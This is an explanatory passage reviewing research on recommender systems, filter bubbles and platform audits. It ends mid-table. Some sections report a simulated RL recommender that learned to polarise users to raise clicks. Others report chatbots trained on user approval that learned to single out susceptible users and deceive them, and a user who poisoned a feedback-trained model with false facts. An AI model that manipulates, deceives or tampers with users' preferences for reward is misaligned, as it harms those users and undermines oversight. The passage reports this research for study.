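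The full simulation had 200 items, of which each user tried 20. Without recommendations, each choice tended to be closer to the one before. Aridor and colleagues then added a recommender that combined each item's actual shared appeal with the user's own expectations. Users explored more widely and enjoyed their choices more. But their histories also overlapped more, because everyone was learning about the same widely liked items.

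Among users who didn't mind risk and had no recommendations, those with the most varied histories tended to be worse off, because disappointment had led them to try different things.

Aridor and colleagues designed the model to explain a 2014 study of MovieLens, which had found that people's film choices narrowed even when they did not follow recommendations, so the model's match with that study is not an independent test. The model's recommender is also unusual because it passes on true information and gains nothing from a click, which makes the result weak evidence about feeds that rank by engagement. The model does illustrate why a narrowing of someone's choices over time can't by itself establish a filter bubble.

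### Why a long view can reward changing the user

In all these models the recommender may change people, but mostly as a side effect. A system that ranks by the next response, as X's published formula does, won't give up a click now in order to change the user later. Reinforcement learning can produce a system that does, because it trains a program by trial and error to maximise its total reward over a series of actions. The program can therefore learn to take an action that earns little now if it leads to more reward later. The computer scientist Stuart Russell warned in 2019 that a recommender trained in this way might learn to alter people's interests and beliefs because doing so increases its reward.

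Two recommendations are enough to see how. Suppose a person clicks on gardening videos half the time, whatever else they have seen. They click on videos about a row at the local council only 30% of the time, but seeing one leaves them indignant, and raises the chance that they click on another to 80%. (The figures are invented.)

| Sequence of videos | First click | Second click | Expected clicks |
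|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening, gardening | 50% | 50% | 1.0 |
| Gardening, council row | 50% | 30% | 0.8 |
| Council row, gardening | 30% | 50% | 0.8 |
| Council row, council row | 30% | 80% | 1.1 |

A system rewarded only for the next click shows gardening both times. A system rewarded for total clicks shows the council row first, even though this person is less likely to want that video, because the indignation it causes makes the second click more likely. Such systems usually give later rewards less weight, but starting with the council row still earns more reward if the second click counts for more than two thirds as much as the first. Over ten recommendations instead of two, the advantage grows from 0.1 clicks to 2.5 if the indignation lasts.

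The calculation doesn't depend on indignation, and the same figures could describe someone who is lukewarm about opera until they hear some. Whether a change amounts to manipulation is a moral question that can't be answered from clicks. Clicks aren't even enough to show that a user's tastes changed, because one of Aridor and colleagues' users would leave the same record on discovering a taste for opera they had always had.

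### A program that learned to polarise

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023; first version 2021) tested whether a learning program would find such a strategy by itself. It defines "user tampering" by comparing the policy a system has learned with the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on what users want. If the two policies ever recommend different things, the system is exploiting its influence over the user. This definition is broad enough to cover the opera lover too.

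Their simulation had five users and three sources of political articles: left, centre and right. A "strong left" user, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others. Drawing on research that had found exposure to opposing views can polarise people, they made each article from the opposing side increase a left-wing or right-wing user's chance of clicking on articles from their own side, up to 75%. The program made 30 recommendations per user and earned one point per click. Its only inputs were the number of articles it had shown from each source and how many of those the user had clicked on. It used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of every action in every situation.

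The program learned a three-phase strategy. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed left-wing users mostly centrist and left-wing articles to identify what kind of user they were. In the second quarter it showed them mainly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on, and in the second half it showed them left-wing articles, which they clicked on more than before. It did the same with right-wing users, with left and right swapped. The centrist user, whom the rule did not affect, got centrist articles. The program also used the strategy on four kinds of user that were not in its training.

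The incentive can be large. Suppose each opposing article raises the chance of a click on the user's own side by a fifth (again an invented figure). Four right-wing articles raise the strong left user's chance of clicking a left-wing article from 40% to the maximum, and 26 left-wing articles after that bring the total to about 20 clicks, compared with 12 from showing 30 left-wing articles.

Kasirzadeh and Evans report that a crude alternative, which recommended the first ten articles at random and then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned similar rewards. They take this to mean that the program kept learning an unsafe strategy although a safer one would have earned about as much reward. But ten random articles include about three from the opposing side, and under the invented figure three are enough to raise 40% to 69%. The alternative may have done well partly because it polarised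 people by accident.

The experiment shows that an ordinary learning method will find and use this kind of influence where it exists. The authors wrote the influence into the simulation, at a strength that worked within 30 articles, and nothing else changed the simulated users' views. They accept that the set-up was highly abstract and reveals little about how tampering would look on a real platform.

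They also explain why one obvious fix is problematic. A designer could record what each user likes at the start and reward the system only for engagement that this record predicts. The system would gain nothing by changing the user's interests, but it would also keep neglecting politics for someone who had since become interested in it for reasons unrelated to the system.

### Penalising unwanted shifts

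A better repair needs some idea of how a person's tastes would have developed without interference. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose to estimate this before a new recommender goes live. They train a neural network on past records of what people saw and chose, and use it to infer how those people's preferences were changing and predict how they would change under the new system. The designers then compare the prediction with "safe shifts", which are changes they are willing to trust.

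Carroll and colleagues offer two baselines for judging how a recommender changes its users' preferences. The first is the user's initial preferences, so any change counts against the system. They call this very crude, since people's tastes change anyway. The second is how preferences would shift if the recommender picked items at random. Ideally, they would use the tastes of someone who knew everything on offer and chose freely, but nobody can observe such a person. A random feed at least removes the recommender's own choices.

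The penalised system then scores every chosen item three times and adds up the results:

score = value to the user now + value to the user as they were at the start + value to the user as they would be after a random feed

An item that appeals only to the person the feed has created does well on one count and badly on two.

The test used simulated users who all started with similar tastes. Users with certain other tastes made more predictable choices, which made them easier to engage, so a system could gain by steering users toward those tastes. The table shows average totals over ten rounds for recommenders trained directly on the simulated users.

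| Recommender | Value to the user now | To the user at the start | To the user after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next response only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Next response only, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Plain reinforcement learning got the most engagement, by showing people items that would have been worth nothing to them when they arrived. The penalty reversed this. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, a drop of about 30%, which is more than the "slightly lower engagement" that Carroll and colleagues describe. It also ended up below that of the unpenalised next-response system. A drop that large would matter to a company, and Facebook weakened its "bad for the world" model for a similar reason.

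The system that optimised only for the user's next response also changed people's tastes, though less. Optimising over such a short horizon removes the incentive to change users, but some of the change still happens.

In practice a company would have to train and check its system on estimated preferences, so the study tested this too. The neural network overestimated the plain reinforcement learner's total score, at 8.91 when the true figure was 6.33, but it still ranked the penalised version well ahead. A penalised system trained entirely on the network's simulated users also did well on the "real" ones.

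The choice of reference remains the weak point. A random feed still depends on what people upload, so it hardly shows what life would be like without the platform. It would also rarely lead anyone to opera, so a recommender that did would be penalised. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will flag harmless changes, and they want a flag to prompt a closer look. They also say they designed the simulation so that reinforcement learning could gain by manipulating people. Curmei and colleagues criticise the simulated users, who tend to adopt whatever tastes they expect the feed to satisfy. That behaviour comes from an economic theory of chosen preferences, and Carroll and colleagues do not discuss whether people on real feeds act this way.

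### Chatbots trained on approval

A thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer is a similar kind of engagement data, and a company can train on it directly. A user who wrongly believes that the chatbot has booked their flight may give the same thumbs-up as one who has a ticket. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to pick them out and behaved properly with everyone else. The polarising recommender also distinguished between users before acting, but a chatbot can win approval with one false statement, without changing what the user wants.

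Later work has mostly taken other approaches. The introduction to *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) cites evidence that deception can survive both safety training and training with human feedback. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) studied people instead of simulated users, in experiments on public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India. It measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from whether participants change their beliefs or their decisions, some of which had real stakes. The separation matters because a model can try to manipulate people and fail. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) focuses on measuring and detecting manipulation aimed at vulnerable users.

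Users can also change the model. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Hypnosis* that a single user, using only prompts and votes, could plant false facts in a model that trains on user feedback, and that the change then reached everyone who used it.

### Do deployed recommenders do this?

In 2019 Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon posted *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people debate how to do the most good. They argued that thousands of engineers were optimising numbers only weakly related to what users care about, and that the result was extremely addictive software whose side effects included political radicalisation. They estimated that people spent about 2.4 billion hours a day on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, or 100 million years of human life every year. If better recommendations made that time 1% better, the gain would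 be worth a million years of healthy life annually, though they stressed that the true figure could be a hundred times larger or smaller. Their main argument, however, was that recommenders would be a good place to practise making more powerful AI systems do what people want.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that the essay contained almost no evidence of a problem. Of its four links on harm, two went to news articles, one to a study of what users believed about Facebook's algorithm, and one to a paper on phones and mental capacity. Shah asked why anyone should blame recommenders for the effect in that last paper when the cause could just as easily be email. Shah, who did not claim that recommenders were harmless, argued that nobody could tell whether a given change would help or hurt without a clear problem to fix. For example, a system trained on people's considered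 judgements might remove all the "mindless fun" that they had come for.

One author agreed that the evidence was "quite weak and speculative", and in October 2021 they added a note to the essay saying so. The author still expected some changes, such as opening these systems to outside researchers, to do good even if recommenders were causing no harm. Shah replied by describing how each change could go wrong. For example, outside scrutiny might reveal biases so embarrassing that a company would scrap a useful system.

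Someone who worked on Netflix's recommender commented that they did not know what it would mean for a recommender to be "aligned" with its users, or how to measure it. They added that people would certainly prefer Netflix's suggestions to random ones. Another reader was less sure, having tried to switch off YouTube's recommendations because they took up too much time.

The sharpest disagreement was about reinforcement learning. The author thought a small but growing share of recommenders were trained this way, and maintained that these could already carry out complex and novel sequences of actions to reach a goal. Shah asked how anyone knew that, and thought it better to see reinforcement learning systems as repeating what had worked before, apart from a few very large projects such as the game-playing program AlphaZero.

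Shah's description fits the polarising program rather well, yet the program still polarised its users. It had no understanding of politics and repeated sequences that had worked on earlier simulated users. Tampering therefore doesn't require anything like a plan, but its effect on later clicks must be strong and quick enough for training to detect among everything else that happens in a user's life.

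It is not yet known whether feeds change real tastes that strongly. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues cited work at YouTube and Meta as evidence that long-run optimisation was spreading, but wrote that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured". A company could start to measure the effect on tastes by randomly assigning people to different recommenders for some months, then offering them all the same menu and comparing what they pick. Field experiments have done something similar for political attitudes, though changing someone's opinions is different from changing what they want to watch.

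## Test accounts and browsing records: do recommendations narrow what people see?

It is hard to observe whether a feed changes what people want, but researchers can record what it shows them. The difficulty is working out what they would have seen without its recommendations. If 80% of the political videos YouTube recommends to someone are right-wing, the recommender may be pushing that person to the right, or it may only be repeating what they already watch. If 90% of the political videos they look for on their own are right-wing, the recommender is pulling them slightly towards the middle.

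These cases are hard to tell apart using either browsing records or test accounts. Browsing records usually show what people clicked on but not what else was on offer. Test accounts show what the system offers, but they have no wishes to compare it with. Much of the dispute over YouTube "rabbit holes", in which recommendations supposedly lead an ordinary viewer by small steps to extremist videos, comes from these limitations.

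### Scripted accounts

Audits record what a working platform shows to users or test accounts. Many use "sock puppets", which are accounts operated by a scripted program. In *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube*, Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues (2021) used them to create a filter bubble and then try to undo it. For each topic, ten accounts each watched 40 popular videos that promoted a false claim, such as a conspiracy theory about 9/11, and then 40 that debunked it. The program saved YouTube's recommendations after every video and ran a set of searches after every second one.

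The researchers labelled each item 1 if it promoted the false claim, −1 if it debunked it and 0 if it did neither. They scored a list of recommendations by its plain average. For search results, where the top places matter more, they weighted each label by its position:

score = Σ *x*ᵣ(*n* − *r* + 1) / (*n*(*n* + 1)/2)

Here *x*ᵣ is the label of the result in position *r*, and *n* is the number of results. A list of three results might have a conspiracy video first, a neutral one second and a debunking video third. Its plain average is 0, which looks balanced, but its weighted score is 0.33. The choice of formula can therefore affect whether a list counts as slanted.

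Watching debunking videos generally reduced the misinformation YouTube showed, but the size of the reduction depended on the topic, and in some situations no real bubble had formed. Tomlein and colleagues also compared their results from March 2021 with a similar audit from 2019. YouTube had promised improvements between the two audits, and they found less misinformation about the moon landings and "chemtrails" but more about vaccines.

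Results from test accounts depend heavily on the script the accounts follow, and hardly anyone watches 40 conspiracy videos in a row. It can also be unclear what the system is responding to. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) argues that existing designs don't separate the platform's response to the information it holds about a user, such as a declared age, from its response to what the user does. It proposes changing that information while keeping the user's behaviour fixed.

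### Who watches extreme channels, and how they get there

Records of real people's browsing don't rely on an artificial script. For *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (2022), Chen, Nyhan and colleagues persuaded 1,181 Americans to install a browser extension that recorded the pages they visited between July and December 2020. Unusually, the extension also saved the recommendations YouTube showed beside each video.

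The study used experts' lists to identify two kinds of channel. "Alternative" channels present discredited views as unfairly marginalised, and the most prominent was Joe Rogan's. "Extremist" channels included those of white supremacists. In all, 15% of participants watched an alternative channel and 6% watched an extremist one. But 1.7% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on alternative channels, and 0.6% for 80% of the time spent on extremist ones. People who had expressed hostility towards women in a survey two years earlier watched these channels much more.

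People who subscribed to at least one alternative channel produced 93% of the views of alternative videos, and the equivalent figure for extremist videos was 85%. About half of these views came from outside YouTube, for example through links on other social media, which is only somewhat more than the 42% for mainstream news channels.

Earlier arguments about rabbit holes lacked a precise definition. Chen and colleagues set four conditions and counted how many cases remained as they applied each in turn.

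| Condition, added to those above it | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| It took them to a more extreme type of channel | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| They did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| They did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

So rabbit holes were rare, but 3% of a user base as large as YouTube's is a lot of people, and Chen and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound. The last two conditions also treat a subscription as a sign of what someone already wanted. A person who subscribed in 2018 after following a recommendation would not count as a case, even though the recommendation may have created their interest. These records also begin after YouTube changed its system in 2019 to recommend less "borderline" content.

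In the records, 54% of the recommendations shown beside extremist videos led to more alternative or extremist videos. Among the recommendations that viewers followed from those videos, the figure was 74%. The recommender offered these viewers plenty of similar material, and they chose an even more one-sided selection from it.

### Bots that copy a real person

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, combined real histories with test accounts. The histories came from a Nielsen panel that recorded the desktop browsing of nearly 88,000 Americans in 2021 and 2022. The researchers picked 125 people, of whom 32 watched almost only centrist news and 93 watched mostly far-right news. Such people made up only about 1% of the histories, so the researchers included far more of them than a random sample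 would have.

For each person, four logged-in accounts first watched the same 60 videos in the order that the person had watched them. This gave YouTube the same evidence about all four. One account then continued with the person's next 60 videos. The other three stopped copying and followed simple rules for 60 videos:

- always play the "up next" video at the top of the sidebar
- play a random video from the top 30 in the sidebar
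- play a random video from the top 15 on the homepage.

The researchers scored every video by the political leaning of its channel and calculated:

preference = partisanship of the person's own viewing − partisanship of the rule-following bot's viewing

A positive gap means the person went further than the recommendations alone would have taken them. The average gap was positive for all three rules and largest for the homepage. It was small for centrists and grew with the amount of far-right content in the person's history. It did not change over the 60 videos. Additional experiments with far-left viewers, and with bots that subscribed to the person's most-visited channels, gave similar results.

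Some people in the panel had watched several far-right videos in quick succession just before the bots split up. After such a burst, the gap between person and bot was wider, because the person's viewing had become more extreme and the recommendations had not shifted as far. Earlier research had found that these bursts predict more partisan viewing later. The wider gap counts against one possible explanation, that YouTube overreacts to them.

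A second experiment measured how quickly recommendations change when a viewer's habits do. Bots watched either 30 or 120 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist's. However long the far-right history, the sidebar looked like a centrist's after about 30 centrist videos, or about six days for someone who watches five a day. The homepage changed more slowly, especially after the longer history, and still showed a few far-right videos after 90 centrist ones.

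This is strong evidence against the simple version of the rabbit-hole claim. A far-right viewer who let YouTube choose everything in early 2023, when the bots ran, would on average have moved towards the centre. Hosseinmardi and colleagues also conclude that consumption mostly reflects individual preferences, which is harder to establish. The people whose viewing they copied were already choosing partly from YouTube's suggestions, so the experiment compares a person using the recommender with the recommender running alone, and includes nobody who watched without recommendations. If years of recommendations had already shaped someone's tastes, the comparison would count the result as that person's preference. Carroll and colleagues faced a similar difficulty when they looked for a baseline for preference shifts.

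Chen and colleagues' figures suggest that recommendations can also be moderate on average and still make the next extreme video easy to find for someone who wants it. The bots watched months' worth of videos in two or three days, which affects the forgetting times if YouTube's system takes account of the days that pass as well as the videos watched. The study also left out mobile phones, and a fifth of the videos had no partisan score.

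Some earlier audits of YouTube found that chains of recommendations led towards extreme content. A more recent one found no extremist rabbit holes and only very mild ideological narrowing. Researchers still disagree about whether YouTube's recommendations lean left or right overall.

### TikTok and other short-video feeds

YouTube viewers usually pick from a list, whereas on TikTok the next video starts automatically, so findings about one may not apply to the other. Audits of short-video feeds have become much more common since 2025, and their results differ considerably.

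The most detailed audit is *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, by Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026). They ran 68 accounts through American servers, most of them in September 2025. Each account used a language model to judge from a video's description and soundtrack whether it matched the account's assigned interests, rather than following a fixed list. The account watched, liked and bookmarked the videos that matched and skipped the rest after a second or two.

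In one part of the study, 32 accounts began by searching for and watching 25 videos on one side of a contested topic. For the next 15 days they spent up to an hour a day on the feed, where they also watched any cooking videos that came up. The eight accounts for each topic received very different amounts of it in total:

| Topic | Videos on the topic over 15 days |
|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 |
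| Flat earth | 735 |
| Vaccines | 126 |
| Climate change | 6 |

Cooking videos came to dominate the feeds of the last three groups, while politics stayed at roughly 60% to 80% of the first group's feeds. Accounts that started with anti-vaccine videos were shown an average of only two vaccine videos over the whole period. Pecher and colleagues see signs that TikTok suppresses topics with a lot of misinformation, and they point out that vaccine hashtags are about as popular as those about US politics.

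The design could also have exaggerated a small difference. An account can only show interest in what appears on its feed. If climate videos are slightly scarce at first, the account likes few of them and many cooking videos, and each like for a cooking video brings more of them. The test account's own rules drive this feedback loop, which is the same one as in the allotment example.

Political accounts mostly received videos from their own side, and this tendency did not strengthen over time. Four more accounts, which watched both sides equally in January 2026, received mostly left-leaning political videos. On a scale from −1 (all left-leaning) to 1 (all right-leaning), their mix moved from about −0.7 to −0.8. Before the 2024 election, the imbalance had gone the other way. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025) reports 323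 experiments in three states, in which test accounts viewed about 394,000 videos. Accounts that started with Republican content received about 11.8% more videos from their own side than accounts that started with Democratic content did, and the Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more from the opposing side. Both audits may be right, because Pecher and colleagues suggest that their result may partly reflect which videos were popular during the events of January 2026.

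Test accounts must also give the system enough information to personalise what it shows. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) reports that having accounts passively watch a large number of partisan election videos did not produce meaningful political personalisation. The study then added active searches. An audit may therefore report no filter bubble because its accounts gave the system too little information.

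Platforms also differ, and the differences vary by user. *PersonaAct* (2026) tested Bilibili, Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok) and Kuaishou with software agents that imitated particular users. It distinguishes a bubble's breadth (how varied the content is) from its depth (how hard it is to leave). For one imitated user, the score for ease of escape was similar on Douyin (0.29) and Kuaishou (0.27), but for another it was 0.11 on Douyin and 0.24 on Kuaishou. *A Keyframe-Based Approach for Auditing Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (Cakmak and Agarwal, 2025) found that chains of recommendations drifted away from their starting topic, and that the drift differed between politically sensitive and general topics.

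Test accounts do not belong to real viewers, so some researchers ask people to donate their viewing histories. In November 2026, TikTok for Science's *Did TikTok fuel the violence of autumn 2026 in France?* (2026) reported on 964,000 public videos about the protests in France, with 16 billion views in total. Videos showing violence received 14% of the views. That share could mean that everyone saw a little violence or that a few people saw almost nothing else, so the researchers have asked TikTok users to share what they watched. Records of real use can also show how much of a feed is personalised. According to *AutoLike* (2025), an earlier analysis of such data found that TikTok personalised between 30% and 50% of what it showed, and that liking and following had the most influence.

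### Putting a language model in charge of the order

A different recommender system might narrow people's viewing even if YouTube's present one does not narrow it much. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a language model reorders YouTube's suggestions. They reused data from the counterfactual bots to build 9,848 short sessions from the histories of 97 people. Each session had ten videos a person had watched and the 30 suggestions YouTube then made to the account copying that person's viewing. Three models reordered the suggestions using summaries of both the watched and the suggested videos. The main results cover people whose recent viewing leaned right, because the data contained far fewer sessions that leaned left.

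When the instructions asked only for a good match with the person's history, the models' rankings were more relevant than YouTube's. They also placed videos from the person's own political side higher. In YouTube's order, a video from that side had a 50% chance of ranking above one that was not from that side, the same as in a shuffled list. The models raised this to between 59% and 71%, and the top ten suggestions became less politically varied.

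The next table gives the chance that a conspiratorial or extreme video would rank above one that was neither. The chance was 48% in YouTube's own order.

| Instructions | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.6 Sol | Qwen3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the person's history | 61% | 50% | 62% |
| Also add variety and demote conspiratorial or extreme content | 43% | 24% | 29% |

Two of the three models therefore promoted such material when asked only to personalise. Ghasemian and colleagues could not establish why Sol did not, but it may have stricter safeguards. In a related test, it refused 590 of 600 explicit requests for partisan rankings. The fuller instructions reduced the problem in all three models. They also removed much of the gain in relevance, but the results were still at least as relevant as YouTube's order.

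The models had no instruction to consider politics. In another test, with invented histories, every suggestion was about the same topic as the videos in the history, and the models still favoured the side that the history leaned towards. A simpler method, which ranked videos by how similar their text was to that of videos the person had watched, did the same. People on different political sides use different language, so a system that matches the language of past videos will also match some of their politics.

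Nobody watched these reordered lists, so the experiment measures exposure, not what people would have clicked on. Human reviewers also agreed with only 62% of the cases that the classifier called conspiratorial or extreme. The same labels applied to every ranking, so comparisons between rankings are more reliable than the figures for any one ranking. Ghasemian and colleagues see YouTube's 50% as consistent with evidence that its recommender works against narrow matching. But that figure only describes the order of 30 videos that YouTube had already selected for this person. If 25 of the 30 were right-wing, a neutral order would still produce a one-sided list.

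### One person, several verdicts

The disagreements go well beyond YouTube and TikTok. *A systematic review of echo chamber research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined 129 studies, using "echo chamber" to include filter bubbles. It counted 69 studies that supported the existence of echo chambers, 34 with mixed results and 25 that found little or no support, which leaves one study unaccounted for.

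The 69 to 25 split partly reflects differences in method and country, so it doesn't settle whether algorithms create bubbles. Most of the studies (78) analysed large sets of online data, often by mapping who follows or shares whom. These tended to find clusters of like-minded people, which could form under any algorithm or none. Surveys, which mostly asked about all the media people use, tended to find that they also came across opposing views elsewhere. The United States was the subject of 54 studies, and American and British studies supported the idea of bubbles more often than those from Germany, France or the Netherlands. Hartmann and colleagues wonder whether divided societies produce echo chambers online, rather than the reverse.

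A hypothetical example shows the effect of these choices. Nadia, a left-leaning woman, uses a video app, and researchers know everything about her viewing. Of every 100 videos in her feed, 40 are about politics and 20 each are about cooking, football and travel. Without personalisation, the app would show her 10 about politics and 30 about each of the other topics.

| What the researchers measure | Nadia's figure | What they compare it with | Is she in a bubble? |
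|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of topics in her feed | 1.33 | 1.31 in the unpersonalised feed | No |
| Left-wing share of political videos in her feed | 90% | 50% in the unpersonalised feed | Yes |
| The same share | 90% | 95% from the accounts she follows | No |
| Left-wing share of political videos she finishes | 100% | 90% of those in her feed | Yes, by her own choice |
| Left-wing share of all her news, including radio | 60% | 50% in an even mix | Hardly |

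The first row uses entropy, a standard measure of variety that Ghasemian and colleagues also used for political leanings. It equals −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is each topic's share of the feed, and is highest when all the shares are equal. Nadia's feed is very slightly more varied than the unpersonalised one, although it has four times as much politics.

The same figure leads to opposite conclusions in the second and third rows. The right comparison depends on what would replace the algorithm. If Nadia would otherwise read posts from the accounts she follows, the recommender has slightly widened her view, but if she follows hardly anyone and would otherwise see whatever is popular, the recommender has narrowed her view a great deal.

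Albert, Leysen and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?*, found the same confusion when they analysed 40 studies in detail. Some studies look for the bubble in what the system shows, some in what users do with it and some in what users come to want. Nadia's table covers what the app shows her and what she does with it, but not whether her tastes have changed. Whether a one-sided feed alters her political attitudes is a separate question that needs experiments.

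Researchers also have to specify whose variety they are measuring. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo and colleagues, 2024), which reviewed 144 articles, distinguishes variety for one person from variety across a whole platform. The two can move in opposite directions. If an app gave everyone the same hundred varied videos, each person might see a wider range than before, while users as a group would see far fewer different videos. Recommendations had a similar effect on the simulated users in Aridor and colleagues' study.

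Albert and colleagues also criticise researchers for concentrating on the ranking algorithm. Few of the studies they analysed varied the interface, the stock of available items or the people who intervene in what gets recommended. An audit that changes only the ranking would not show whether Nadia's 90% would fall or rise if the app let her choose from a list instead of playing the next video automatically. It might rise, since she finishes only the left-wing videos.

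## Comparing feeds with what users say they want

The audits of YouTube and TikTok inferred what people wanted from what they watched. Two audits of Twitter, one before it became X and one after, used surveys of users instead. In the first, users said whether they wanted to see particular posts. In the second, they said what they valued in life, and the audit checked whether the feed promoted posts that expressed the same values.

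### What people thought of their own feeds

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension saved the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking had chosen for each person, and covered the page so that the person could not read them yet. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest posts from the accounts the person followed.

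Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order. For each post, they rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether it was political. If it was, they also said which way it leaned, whether it attacked the other side, and how it made them feel about the left and the right. Finally, they said whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter.

| Average rating | Newest posts | Engagement ranking | Difference in standard deviations |
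|---|---|---|---|
| Author's anger (0 to 4) | 0.35 | 0.55 | +0.47 |
| Share of posts hostile to the author's political opponents | 8.5% | 11.6% | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger (0 to 4) | 0.31 | 0.41 | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness (0 to 4) | 0.94 | 1.03 | +0.12 |
| Reader's feeling about the other side after the post (−2 to 2) | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such posts (−1 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.53 | +0.06 |
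| The same, political posts only | 0.52 | 0.47 | −0.18 |

Milli and colleagues averaged the anger in each person's newest posts. These averages had a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, which is roughly the typical gap between one person's newest-first feed and the average one. The engagement ranking raised anger by about 0.19 points, or 0.47 standard deviations. Under that ranking, readers saw some anger in 26% of posts, up from 18%, and in 62% of political posts, up from 52%.

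The effect on readers' opinion of their political opponents was smaller. Even in the engagement feed, 59% of political posts left that opinion unchanged, though the share that made it "much worse" rose from 12% to 16%. Readers felt slightly happier with the engagement feed, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected it to make people happier and less angry, because companies test their rankings for how well they keep users.

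Overall, people wanted similar shares of the posts in the engagement feed (65%) and the newest-first feed (63%). But they did not want 22% of the political posts in the engagement feed, compared with 16% of those in the newest-first feed. Both feeds contained about the same number of political posts, so the ranking had picked ones that users liked less. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site. The theory of impulsive engagement would predict both results, although people still wanted more than half of the political posts that the ranking picked.

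Some of the difference between the feeds arises because the baseline, which shows the newest posts, favours accounts that post often, such as news organisations. The baseline included 532 posts from Reuters, while the engagement feeds included 14. Replacing news-agency bulletins with almost any other posts would probably make a feed more emotional.

The engagement feeds also contained 1,387 posts by Elon Musk, about 8% of the total, compared with 151 in the newest-first feeds. During the study, the news site Platformer alleged that Twitter was artificially boosting Musk's posts, which Musk denied. The feed that the audit tested that month may therefore not have ranked posts by engagement alone.

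About 77% of the participants leaned left, and they were younger than Twitter users in a national survey. They may also have tired of answering questions about twenty posts. Twitter's past recommendations had probably influenced whom they followed, and therefore what appeared even in the newest-first feed. But the main results held when GPT-4, rather than the readers, rated the posts. Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling* reports that an engagement-based feed on Bluesky, a smaller network, also amplified emotional and toxic posts.

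### Whose values the feed promotes

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared feeds with users' values, which are more general than a wish to see particular posts. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 American X users and measured how much each cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring for others and protecting nature. The list comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, and researchers have tested it in many cultures.

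A browser extension collected each person's "For You" feed and their "Following" feed, which contains posts from accounts they follow. A language model trained on human judgements then scored the values that each post expressed. The researchers estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the "For You" feed. This leaves out posts from accounts that users don't follow, so the study measures how the ranking treats posts that users had already chosen to receive.

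The ranking favoured posts about following rules, keeping society safe and upholding tradition. It tended to demote posts about caring for others and being dependable. To see whose values these were, Epstein and colleagues compared two rankings of the 19 values for each user, one by how much the user cared about them and the other by how strongly the feed promoted them. They used a standard measure called Spearman's correlation, which, when there are no ties, equals:

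ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *d* is the difference between a value's positions in the two rankings, and *n* is the number of values, 19. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0.

People follow accounts that share their values to a moderate extent, but X's selection from those accounts leans slightly the other way. The average correlation between people's own values and those in posts from the accounts they followed was 0.302. For the values that X's feed promoted, it was −0.150. A value's position in a person's own ranking typically differs from its position in the posts by 6.5 places for followed accounts and 8.3 for what the feed promoted, compared with 7.7 if the rankings were unrelated (all root mean squares).

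The correlation was −0.229 for Democrats and −0.041 for Republicans. In a replication, it was −0.199 for Democrats and 0.037 for Republicans, so the evidence of misalignment is consistent only for Democrats. In an article that Stuff republished, the researchers wrote that the promoted content was more than four times more misaligned for Democrats. That ratio means little because the Republican figure is close to zero and changed sign in the replication.

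A post can also clash with a user's values and still be wanted. Someone who cares little about tradition may still want to read about a church that is closing. This may be why the two audits give such different impressions, with Milli and colleagues' participants wanting nearly two thirds of the posts the ranking selected. X users noticed little wrong. When the researchers asked which values they thought the feed promoted, their answers correlated slightly and positively with their own values, at 0.162 for Republicans and 0.031 for Democrats.

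### When a reply is an objection

To explain the clash, Epstein and colleagues looked at what users did in the 24 hours after the extension collected their feeds. The table gives the correlation between users' own values and the values in the posts they responded to.

| Response | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
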